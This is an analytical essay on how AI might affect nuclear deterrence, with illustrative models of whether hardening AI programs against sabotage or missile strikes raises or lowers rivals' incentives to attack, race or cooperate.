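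China is trying to build something like the system Gottemoeller feared. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz, 2026), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, describes a "Transparent Ocean" program that would link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and use AI to combine their data. In February 2026 the system was still in research and prototyping. Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the ocean transparent, partly because communicating under water is so difficult. He does expect the program to threaten American submarines in narrow waters near China, such as the Taiwan Strait, but American missile submarines have no need to go there.

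Chinese and Russian missile submarines are more exposed than American ones because they are generally easier to hear and stay in smaller seas close to home. According to Horowitz, the Chinese navy acknowledges in its own documents that its crewed submarines are highly vulnerable to American surveillance. An American lead in AI would therefore worry Beijing more than a Chinese lead should worry Washington, at least for submarines.

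New sensors also help the side that is hiding, because a navy can install and maintain them far more easily in its own waters than in its rival's. An American attack submarine hunting missile submarines in Chinese or Russian waters is therefore exposed to the defender's sensors. If those sensors detect attack submarines at three times the rate at which attack submarines detect missile submarines, the defender makes the first detection three times out of four. The United States also has about half as many attack submarines as it had in 1985.

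### Trucks on the road

AI probably threatens mobile launchers more directly than it threatens other hidden weapons. Satellites can photograph them, and the United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. China displays its launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training an AI system to recognize them. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink by orders of magnitude the area that an attacker has to search and then bombard.

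The owner of the launchers can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, using tunnels, driving faster, moving under cloud or building decoys. If a country has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, an AI system that recognizes 95 per cent of the real launchers will still miss five on average. The attacker can lower the system's threshold for identifying a launcher, but will then fire more warheads at decoys. In a crisis the owner could also attack the satellites, although this might start the war it was trying to prevent.

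### Stopping the order to retaliate

Lalwani says American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, radio links and command posts. AI is little help in attacking the bunkers that some countries have 700 meters underground, because finding them is not the problem. Winter-Levy considers a cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to matter here, and the hardest to assess. AI can already find software flaws that people have missed. But an attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, because an intrusion might look like the start of a nuclear attack. A simulation is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system.

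Modernization could make such an attack easier. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that replacing old analog equipment with digital systems can make nuclear command faster and more resilient, but also opens it to new kinds of interference.

Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, recommends keeping command systems physically separate from other networks and sending orders with random codes printed on paper. If the codes are truly random, as long as the message, kept secret and used only once, no computer, however powerful, can break them. He adds that an attacker can usually disable a command system only temporarily, so it must still destroy the weapons before the owner restores contact. Britain's sealed letters and Russia's Perimeter system exist in case contact is never restored.

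An attack on command systems can be dangerous even if it is unlikely to work completely. As in the earlier example, doubt about whether the order to retaliate would get through makes a state more willing to strike first.

### Intercepting what is left

A missile defense has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track warheads traveling at up to 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them. The United States currently has 44 interceptors, according to Pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, while Winter-Levy writes that a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

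Suppose one such submarine survives a first strike and fires all its warheads. A defense that stops 95 per cent of them lets ten through on average. A defense that stops 99 per cent lets two through on average and has only a 13 per cent chance of stopping them all. A defense would have to stop about 99.95 per cent to have a 90 per cent chance of stopping every warhead.

AI could help missile defenses distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from data that rivals can hide or distort during their missile tests. Cost is another obstacle. Winter-Levy cites an American missile defense proposal that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Countries can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a reported range of 10,000 nautical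 miles, which missile defenses cannot intercept.

### Why Fearon doubts a disarming strike

Fearon thinks debate about advanced AI goes wrong when people imagine that it could do anything, because then no defense would be enough. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence could not do, such as break the laws of physics or predict a choice that a commander makes by tossing a coin in private. He also doubts that a superintelligence could reliably estimate whether a disarming strike would work, because such a strike involves thousands of uncertain steps, happens only once and allows no realistic test.

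Suppose a strike has 1,000 steps that must all succeed. If each works 99.99 per cent of the time, the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, but if each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 37 per cent. Spare equipment would improve both chances, but the attacker would still need to know how reliable the steps were, and it could find out only by starting a nuclear war. Better simulations do not solve this, because their results depend on untested assumptions about the enemy.

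States can also keep adapting to protect their hidden forces. Decoys cost less than the things they imitate, and AI may be as useful for deception as for detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes the view of RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects AI to act as a "fog of war machine". If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon notes, nuclear states could put them in large lakes inside their own territory.

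He concedes that he has no answer if AI could control the minds of the people who run the nuclear forces. He considers this fanciful, and doubts that nuclear deterrence would then be anyone's most urgent problem. The more practical weakness in his case is that a government needs years to build decoys, new command links or different submarines, and may not start until it sees the danger.

### What a large lead might change

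Those who expect deterrence to fail usually assume that one side gets far ahead before the other can respond. Perry World House reports that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think superintelligence could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligence could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think this is possible but uncertain, because the weapons are simple, scattered and not connected to any network. Delaney doubts that such an attack would disable every weapon, and thinks it might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation.

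*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case, based on cost rather than unknown inventions. Pimpale argues that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. AI is already widely used in software engineering and has made discoveries in mathematics and physics, and he expects other engineering to follow. The leading state could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to find submarines and launchers, drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

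His detection claims are the weakest part of his argument. Radar satellites can sometimes see the wake of a moving submarine, but Stefanick found no available evidence that they can reliably find one that is deep and slow, as missile submarines on patrol usually are. If these submarines leave no detectable wake, cheaper satellites will not help much.

The savings may also be smaller than Pimpale expects. In the accounts he cites from two rocket companies, research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to make manufacturing and components much cheaper. Pimpale thinks it will, because much of the price of a specialized part covers design and testing. But in his illustration a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so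 a tenfold saving on interceptors would only make the two costs equal. His favorable case, an interceptor for $100,000, requires a hundredfold saving.

A country that AI had made enormously richer might not care about the ratio, since it could outspend its rival. But the rival could see it launching the satellites and interceptors and respond before they were ready. The hardest advance to counter would be one that other states did not notice. Winter-Levy told his interviewer, Rodriguez, that AI might quickly improve how the United States analyzes intelligence it already collects, and that other states might not know this had happened. They would then have no reason to move their launchers or change their patrols in time. An American president would also have to decide whether to fire hundreds of warheads based on an AI system's untested claim that it had found every weapon.

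### When leaders believe it anyway

Leaders may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if engineers are right that it would fail. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that decision-makers' beliefs about advanced AI matter more for deterrence than how fast it is arriving. The advice they get will not be consistent. In 2026, for example, Sanchez published a reassuring study of submarines, while Trinkunas and Lin wrote in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that new technologies call the prospects for strategic stability into question.

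Poseidon is some evidence for Mueller's view. American missile defense has never been able to stop a large Russian attack, but Fearon thinks that Russian worry about it, and about the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, probably contributed to Russia's decision to develop such weapons. If so, a false or premature fear led to a new weapon rather than an attack. But Russia had many years to respond, and a government that expected superintelligence within months would have fewer options.

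Some of those options are dangerous in themselves. Goldstein and Salib suggest a frightened state might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. Pimpale expects states to rely more on launching on warning. Each of these makes retaliation more certain but also makes an accidental war more likely. Even a state far behind in AI could adopt them, long before anyone had built the satellites and interceptors it feared.

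A false belief on the leading side could be just as harmful. Suppose a government thinks its rival's weapons have a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and an AI analysis persuades it that the chance is only 30 per cent. Under the formula used earlier for an attacker's doubts, its threshold for striking first falls from 0.94 to 0.55, whether or not the analysis is correct. Fearon doubts that any government would plan a peacetime attack on this basis. He thinks the risk is greater in a severe crisis or the first days of a war, when each side already fears that the other is about to strike.

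## Would making an AI program visibly unstoppable lower or raise the pressure to attack it?

A government that would never gamble on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons might still consider attacking its data centers. Such an attack can be small or secret, and it can help the attacker without working perfectly. Let B be the harm the rival avoids by stopping the program, and C the cost of attacking, including the retaliation it expects. Under the earlier rule, a rival attacks when

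sB > C

where s is again the chance that the attack succeeds. The model is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose C is 25, and the owner makes the program resilient enough to cut s from 0.6 to 0.1. If B is 100, the average value of an attack falls from 35 points to minus 15, so the rival does not attack. If B is 1,000, an attack is still worth 75 points on average after the change. To deter the rival in that case, the owner would have to push s below 2.5 per cent and convince the rival that it had done so.

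Resilience does not change B, because B depends on what the program will produce. People who expect gradual progress, as Mazarr does, should therefore expect resilience to reduce the pressure to attack, but people who fear a sudden monopoly, as Hendrycks does, should not.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND author Root (2026), uses a set of games to show how much depends on B. The United States and China are modeled as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. In the one-shot game, both economies grow fastest under cooperation, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then added repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow an AI breakthrough. Each addition made the competition fiercer and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because in the textbook version of this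 game, expecting to meet again makes cooperation easier. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root added risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

If the players sabotage each other only to gain an economic edge, B is modest, and resilience should discourage them because sabotage that rarely works is not worth attempting. Wonder weapons make B much larger, and the same resilience may then not be enough to discourage sabotage.

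### Attack now, or wait and see?

The analysis so far assumes the rival knows that the program is dangerous. In practice it would be guessing, and it could wait for better evidence. Suppose B is 100, C is 25 and s is 0.6, but there is only an even chance that the program will prove dangerous. If the rival attacks now, it loses 25 for certain and has a 30 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.6) of avoiding 100 points of harm, so the attack is worth 5. If it waits until it knows, it attacks only if the program is dangerous. That attack is worth 35 (0.6 × 100 − 25), and there is an even chance the rival will need it, so waiting is worth 17.5.

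Now suppose the owner announces that new protection will soon cut s to 0.1. A later attack would then leave the rival worse off, even against a dangerous program, so the rival gains nothing by waiting and attacking now becomes the better choice. If the protection is already finished, attacking would leave the rival worse off both now and later.

| What the rival expects | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting |
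|---|---|---|
| The program stays exposed | 5 | 17.5 |
| Protection will soon be finished | 5 | 0 |
| Protection is already finished | −20 | 0 |

Announcing protection in advance therefore raises the pressure to attack, because rivals have limited time before an attack would no longer work. Israeli leaders saw Iran's mountain sites this way. Revealing the protection only once it is finished removes the reason to attack, provided B is not too large.

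The general condition for attacking early also shows what makes the window dangerous. If h is the chance that the program proves harmful and s₂ is the chance of success later, attacking now beats waiting for evidence when

hB(s − s₂) > (1 − h)C

The left side is what the rival loses by attacking later, when success is less likely, and the right side is what it wastes by attacking a harmless program. If a later attack would not be worthwhile, the rival attacks now whenever hsB exceeds C. In the example, the rival attacks early if it expects s to fall below 0.35, but a later attack remains worthwhile until s falls to 0.25. So any planned protection strong enough to prevent the later attack would provoke the early one.

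The rival has reason to attack early only if it also believes the protection will arrive on time. If it thinks there is an even chance of a long delay, waiting is worth 8.75, still more than attacking at once. With these numbers, it attacks early only if it is more than about 71 per cent sure that the owner will finish before the evidence comes in. Large construction projects often run late, which may be one reason governments so often pass up such chances to attack.

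An owner could try to avoid the problem by building in secret, but this works only if the secret holds. A rival that discovers half-finished shelters may decide that the owner had something to hide. If this raises the rival's estimate of h from 0.5 to 0.8, the value of attacking at once rises from 5 to 23.

Threatening retaliation can make the construction period safer. If the threat raises C from 25 to 35, an early attack has a value of minus 5, even though the program will soon be protected. The United States and China both have forces that could do that much harm in response to a large attack. But if B is 1,000, an early attack is worthwhile until C reaches 300, and probably only a real risk of general war would raise C that far.

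### How long would hardening take?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a particularly long window for attack. It argues that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, so an owner determined to protect one would have to build underground. That would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data center and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars, some of which would otherwise have bought chips. The site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could sabotage it during construction or threaten the owner's other assets before it opened.

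If an ordinary data center takes two years to build, an underground one takes six to ten. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that investment in training AI has doubled every year for nearly a decade. At that pace, spending grows tenfold in a little over three years, and they think adding ten times as many chips to a finished underground site would be prohibitively difficult. By the time the site opened, it might be too small for the leading AI program.

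They cite these figures as reasons not to try. A project this slow is also about the worst kind to announce, because a rival would have years in which an attack would still work. They warn that even rumors of hardening could cause alarm.

How much a bunker changes the rival's decision depends on how fast the rival expects AI to advance. If it expects superintelligence in two years, a bunker that opens in eight will be too late to matter. The rival can stop the program only before it succeeds, so it has reason to act early with or without the bunker. If it expects progress to take decades, it has time to learn more, and a finished bunker may be obsolete before the program becomes dangerous. Construction is most provocative between these extremes, when the rival expects the bunker to open shortly before the program becomes a threat.

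Other forms of protection leave a shorter window for attack, or none, because spare capacity and copies of important software can be useful as soon as they are in place. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises governments to reduce the weaknesses that might invite attack, which is easier when an industry is as large and varied as the American one. Showing a rival redundancy that already exists is more like revealing finished protection than announcing future protection. But companies may resist spending more on protection, because duplicate facilities and tighter security make them less efficient.

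Technical progress may end the period in which an attack could stop an AI program, even if nobody hardens any facilities. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that better algorithms, better chips and methods for spreading training across many sites will eventually allow developers to pass today's frontier without a giant data center. If so, an agreement not to build bunkers would keep programs exposed only for a while.

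Delaney notes that defending against attack would also burden the leading state, taking so much time, effort and money that it might let China catch up. He also describes a weakness that physical defenses would not fix. China might hide malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to trust those models with military work.

### When only missiles are left

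A company can repair software in days or weeks but needs years to construct a blast-proof building. An owner that improves all its defenses as fast as it can will therefore probably shut out hackers long before it can withstand missiles.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think making an AI program visibly unstoppable could be dangerous. Leading AI projects will probably have much better security than they do now, and may be able to use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in their own software. Better surveillance could also make covert sabotage harder. If cyberattacks and sabotage both stopped working, a rival that wanted to restrain the project could only threaten it with missiles, which the authors call "a dangerously unstable situation".

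The illustrative model can include both kinds of attack. Let a missile strike keep s at 0.6 and C at 25, and let a cyberattack succeed 40 per cent of the time, with C at only 2. If B is 100, the cyberattack is worth 38 and the missile strike 35, so the rival chooses the cyberattack, which is quieter. Suppose better computer security then cuts the cyberattack's chance of success to 1 per cent. The cyberattack is now worth minus 1 and the missile strike is still worth 35, so the better security has made an open attack more likely.

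If B is only 40, the cyberattack is worth 14 and the missile strike is worth minus 1, so better computer security leaves the rival with no attack worth making. Blocking the cyberattack deters a rival with a moderate motive but pushes one with a strong motive toward war. In this example, the dividing line is a B of about 42.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a case in which the owner of an AI program starts hiding its most advanced work, and a rival wrongly concludes that a particular data center is training the most powerful system yet. To keep its threat credible, the rival considers firing missiles at the building, which risks nuclear escalation. They add that this instability can arise without perfect computer security, as long as some rivals cannot break in or cannot do enough damage when they do. Even in wars involving the most skilled cyber powers, few cyberattacks have had a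 large effect, so cyber sabotage may already be less effective than its advocates assume.

Iran's drones hit data centers in 2026 before Ukraine's did. In March, early in Iran's war with Israel and the United States, they damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and disrupted cloud services, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. These strikes are weak evidence about what a state would do in peacetime. Iran was not trying to stop anyone's AI research, and it was already under heavy attack, so hitting one more kind of target added little to C.

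After the damage, customers with ordinary websites and databases could run them elsewhere, but a developer training a new model on tens of thousands of closely linked chips would have had more trouble finding a replacement cluster, unless it had kept one ready.

### A leader may attack to stay ahead

In the examples so far, a state that is behind attacks the leader. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and concludes that a preventive attack is more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when a state is trying to prevent one. It finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

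In the model, the leader could be more tempted to attack than its rival because a state that already has AGI may have better weapons and intelligence, which raise s, and better defenses against retaliation, which lower C. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a larger program, with weaker tools, before it knows whether the program will succeed.

The follower's program, rather than the leader's, therefore most needs protection. If it can survive an attack, the leader cannot preserve its monopoly by force and may have to negotiate. This is closer to the Cold War argument that a secure Soviet force gave Washington a reason for restraint. But the follower is likely to be poorer and to have fewer chips, so it would take longer to build the protection, and the leader could watch it do so.

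### Would a protected owner race or slow down?

A state that fears sabotage of its AI program might hold back, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, and might speed up once the fear is gone. But the fear can also make a state hurry. Mazarr points out that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes could prevent the strike. A vulnerable program would then resemble the vulnerable bombers of the 1950s, which a state had reason to use before it lost them.

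Suppose an owner can develop its next system carefully in 24 months, with a 95 per cent chance that the system is safe, or hastily in 12 months, with a 70 per cent chance. Each month, a rival has a 5 per cent chance of wrecking the program if it is unprotected, or half a per cent if it is protected. A competitor close behind has a 4 per cent chance of finishing first in any month. The table gives the owner's chance of finishing first with a safe system.

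| The owner's situation | Careful program | Hasty program |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed, with no close competitor | 28% | 38% |
| Protected, with no close competitor | 84% | 66% |
| Protected, with a close competitor | 32% | 40% |

Protection lets the owner slow down if it was hurrying because of sabotage, but not if it was hurrying to stay ahead of a competitor. The table also leaves out the harm an unsafe system would do. An owner that gave that harm enough weight would choose the careful program in every row.

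Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of simple payoff tables to argue that racing is not the dominant strategy. In the view they reject, each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4, and the other gets nothing. Each therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing is more dangerous, and victory less complete, than this view assumes, so their revised table lowers the payoff to 3 for racing alone and 1 for racing together. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both states.

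The revised payoffs make a weaker case for restraint than they seem to. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 points whether or not it races, but if its rival races, it gets 1 point by racing too and 0 by holding back. Racing therefore never leaves a state worse off, unless its choice affects what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the choice does affect the rival, because a state that sees its rival racing will conclude that it has to race as well.

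Suppose the rival has a 30 per cent chance of racing if the owner holds back and an 80 per cent chance if the owner races. Holding back is then worth 2.1 points and racing 1.4. If the owner's choice raised the rival's chance of racing only from 30 to 40 per cent, racing would be worth 2.2 and would be slightly better. (The authors intend their numbers to show only an order of preference, so the exact figures mean little.)

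An AI program's resilience affects how strongly a rival reacts to it. A rival that can sabotage a racing program has an alternative to racing. If the program is visibly unstoppable, the rival's main options are to accept defeat, negotiate or race harder, and negotiation may look unpromising once the owner has shown that the program can't be stopped.

Speed could also make the situation safer. In her chapter of the Kreps volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI in which each state can misjudge how far the other has got. A faster and more open race would shorten that period. In the waiting model, this would give a frightened rival less time to attack. But it would also give the rival less time to learn that it had nothing to fear, and Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

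### Why a shared catastrophe may not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that the danger of losing control of AI will not restrain an owner whose program is protected from sabotage, and contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence.

In Tan's model two states race to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost I to deploy it. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gains its value, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

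Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe hurts both states equally, so D cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I/π, which is 20 if I is 10 and π is one half. But if D is 200, deploying AGI has a positive value only when V exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and 220 the "suicide region", in which each state rushes to deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good. If D rises to 2,000, the region stretches from 20 to 2,020, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without slowing the race.

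In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so the danger no longer cancels out. Let π now be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, with retaliation costing D if it does not. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

With I at 10 and D at 200, the prize must be worth more than 220 if the strike has an even chance of working. If the enemy's weapons are well protected and π is only 0.1, the threshold rises to 1,900. This is another way of reaching Schelling's conclusion that survivable forces discourage a first strike.

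Protecting an AI program does not have the same effect, because an unsafe AI could harm a rival that did nothing, so the rival cannot make itself safe by waiting.

The weak point in Tan's argument is the assumption that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy an equally dangerous system. Let r be the chance that it does. The threshold for deploying then becomes

(I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π

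With D at 200, the threshold is 20 if the rival is certain to deploy, 60 if the chance is 80 per cent, and 120 if it is 50 per cent. Even a modest chance that the rival will hold back restores some of the catastrophe's deterrent effect. Tan notes that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) allowed for stable cooperation when the harm from unsafe AI exceeded the advantage of being first. That model covers states deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's covers states already in one.

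Protecting both sides' nuclear forces made each government more patient, but visibly protecting both sides' AI programs could make each less willing to wait. While each side can still stop the other's program, neither can be sure that the other will finish. If both programs become unstoppable, each side has more reason to expect the other to deploy, and so less reason to hold back.

### What reassurance could add

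Resilience lowers s, the chance that an attack succeeds. Reassurance about the program's aims lowers h, the rival's estimate that the program is dangerous, and B, the harm that stopping it would avoid, without giving the rival a reason to attack sooner. In the example where protection will soon be finished, an early attack is no longer worthwhile if h falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Reassurance can also make resilience sufficient to prevent an attack when resilience alone would not be. A rival with only a 10 per cent chance of stopping a program will attack if it expects to avoid 1,000 points of harm, but not if it comes to believe that the harm is only 200.

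The promises not to attack that Mazarr proposes would address the owner's fear of sabotage, but the rival would learn nothing from them about what the owner plans to do with its AI. His other suggestions bear more directly on B. The two countries could coordinate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States could also use its new capabilities with restraint, so that other states do not conclude that it means to subjugate them.

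Restraint of that kind may be in the leader's interest. Delaney distinguishes a lead big enough to guarantee victory over any opponent from one so large that the winner would lose almost nothing. A state with only the smaller lead might find that it could subdue China, but that doing so was not worth the lost trade, the diverted resources and the risk to its cities. Chinese leaders who believed this would have less to fear from American success. But they would have to believe it before the United States had the lead, when the commitment problem applies to any American promise of restraint.

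Tan considers having the winner share the prize. With the numbers used above, guaranteeing the loser about 48 per cent of the value would eliminate the suicide region, since finishing second would then be nearly as good as finishing first. But a winner seems unlikely to honor such a guarantee when nobody could force it to. Mueller observes that rewards work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behavior. By that standard, access to chips, models or markets that a rival already has should reassure it more than a share of something that does not yet exist.

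Promises about safety may be easier to believe than promises about power, because an owner that loses control of its AI suffers along with everyone else and so has its own reasons to be careful. But each side may trust only its own precautions, which adds to the incentive to go first. Tan calculates this extra incentive as the harm from a catastrophe, D, multiplied by the difference between a state's estimates of how safe the two systems are. If a state gives its own system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, and D is 200 points, the value of going first rises by 40 points. Exchanging test results and safety methods could shrink that difference without revealing much about military plans.

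Checking what a program is for is harder. In their chapter of the Kreps volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing valuable secrets. They recommend that leading states and companies make military AI recognizable, for example with separate hardware or technical markings. That would make some weapons easier to count, but the program that frightens a rival most might be a general research system with no military markings. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector might eventually examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site was building a dangerous new model. Both governments would have to trust the inspector, and the site's owner would have to give it access.

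Tan adds that inspections could slow development for years but still leave a dangerous moment at the end, when one side is close enough to success to break the agreement and finish alone. A rival that had relied on inspections would then have little time to respond, and few options if the program were also well protected.

Mueller warns that reassurance is slow in any case. Foreign governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions, and they give more weight to actions than to words. A state that races hard will have trouble appearing harmless, though slowing down may not improve its reputation much either. Talks can help a little, and AI was one of the subjects of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, as Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

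Mueller's simplest advice is that the leading state should not exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, since every such claim raises a nervous rival's estimate of B. The American government could follow that advice immediately, but he doubts that it would make much difference, because AI companies are more prominent voices on the subject and need to impress their investors.
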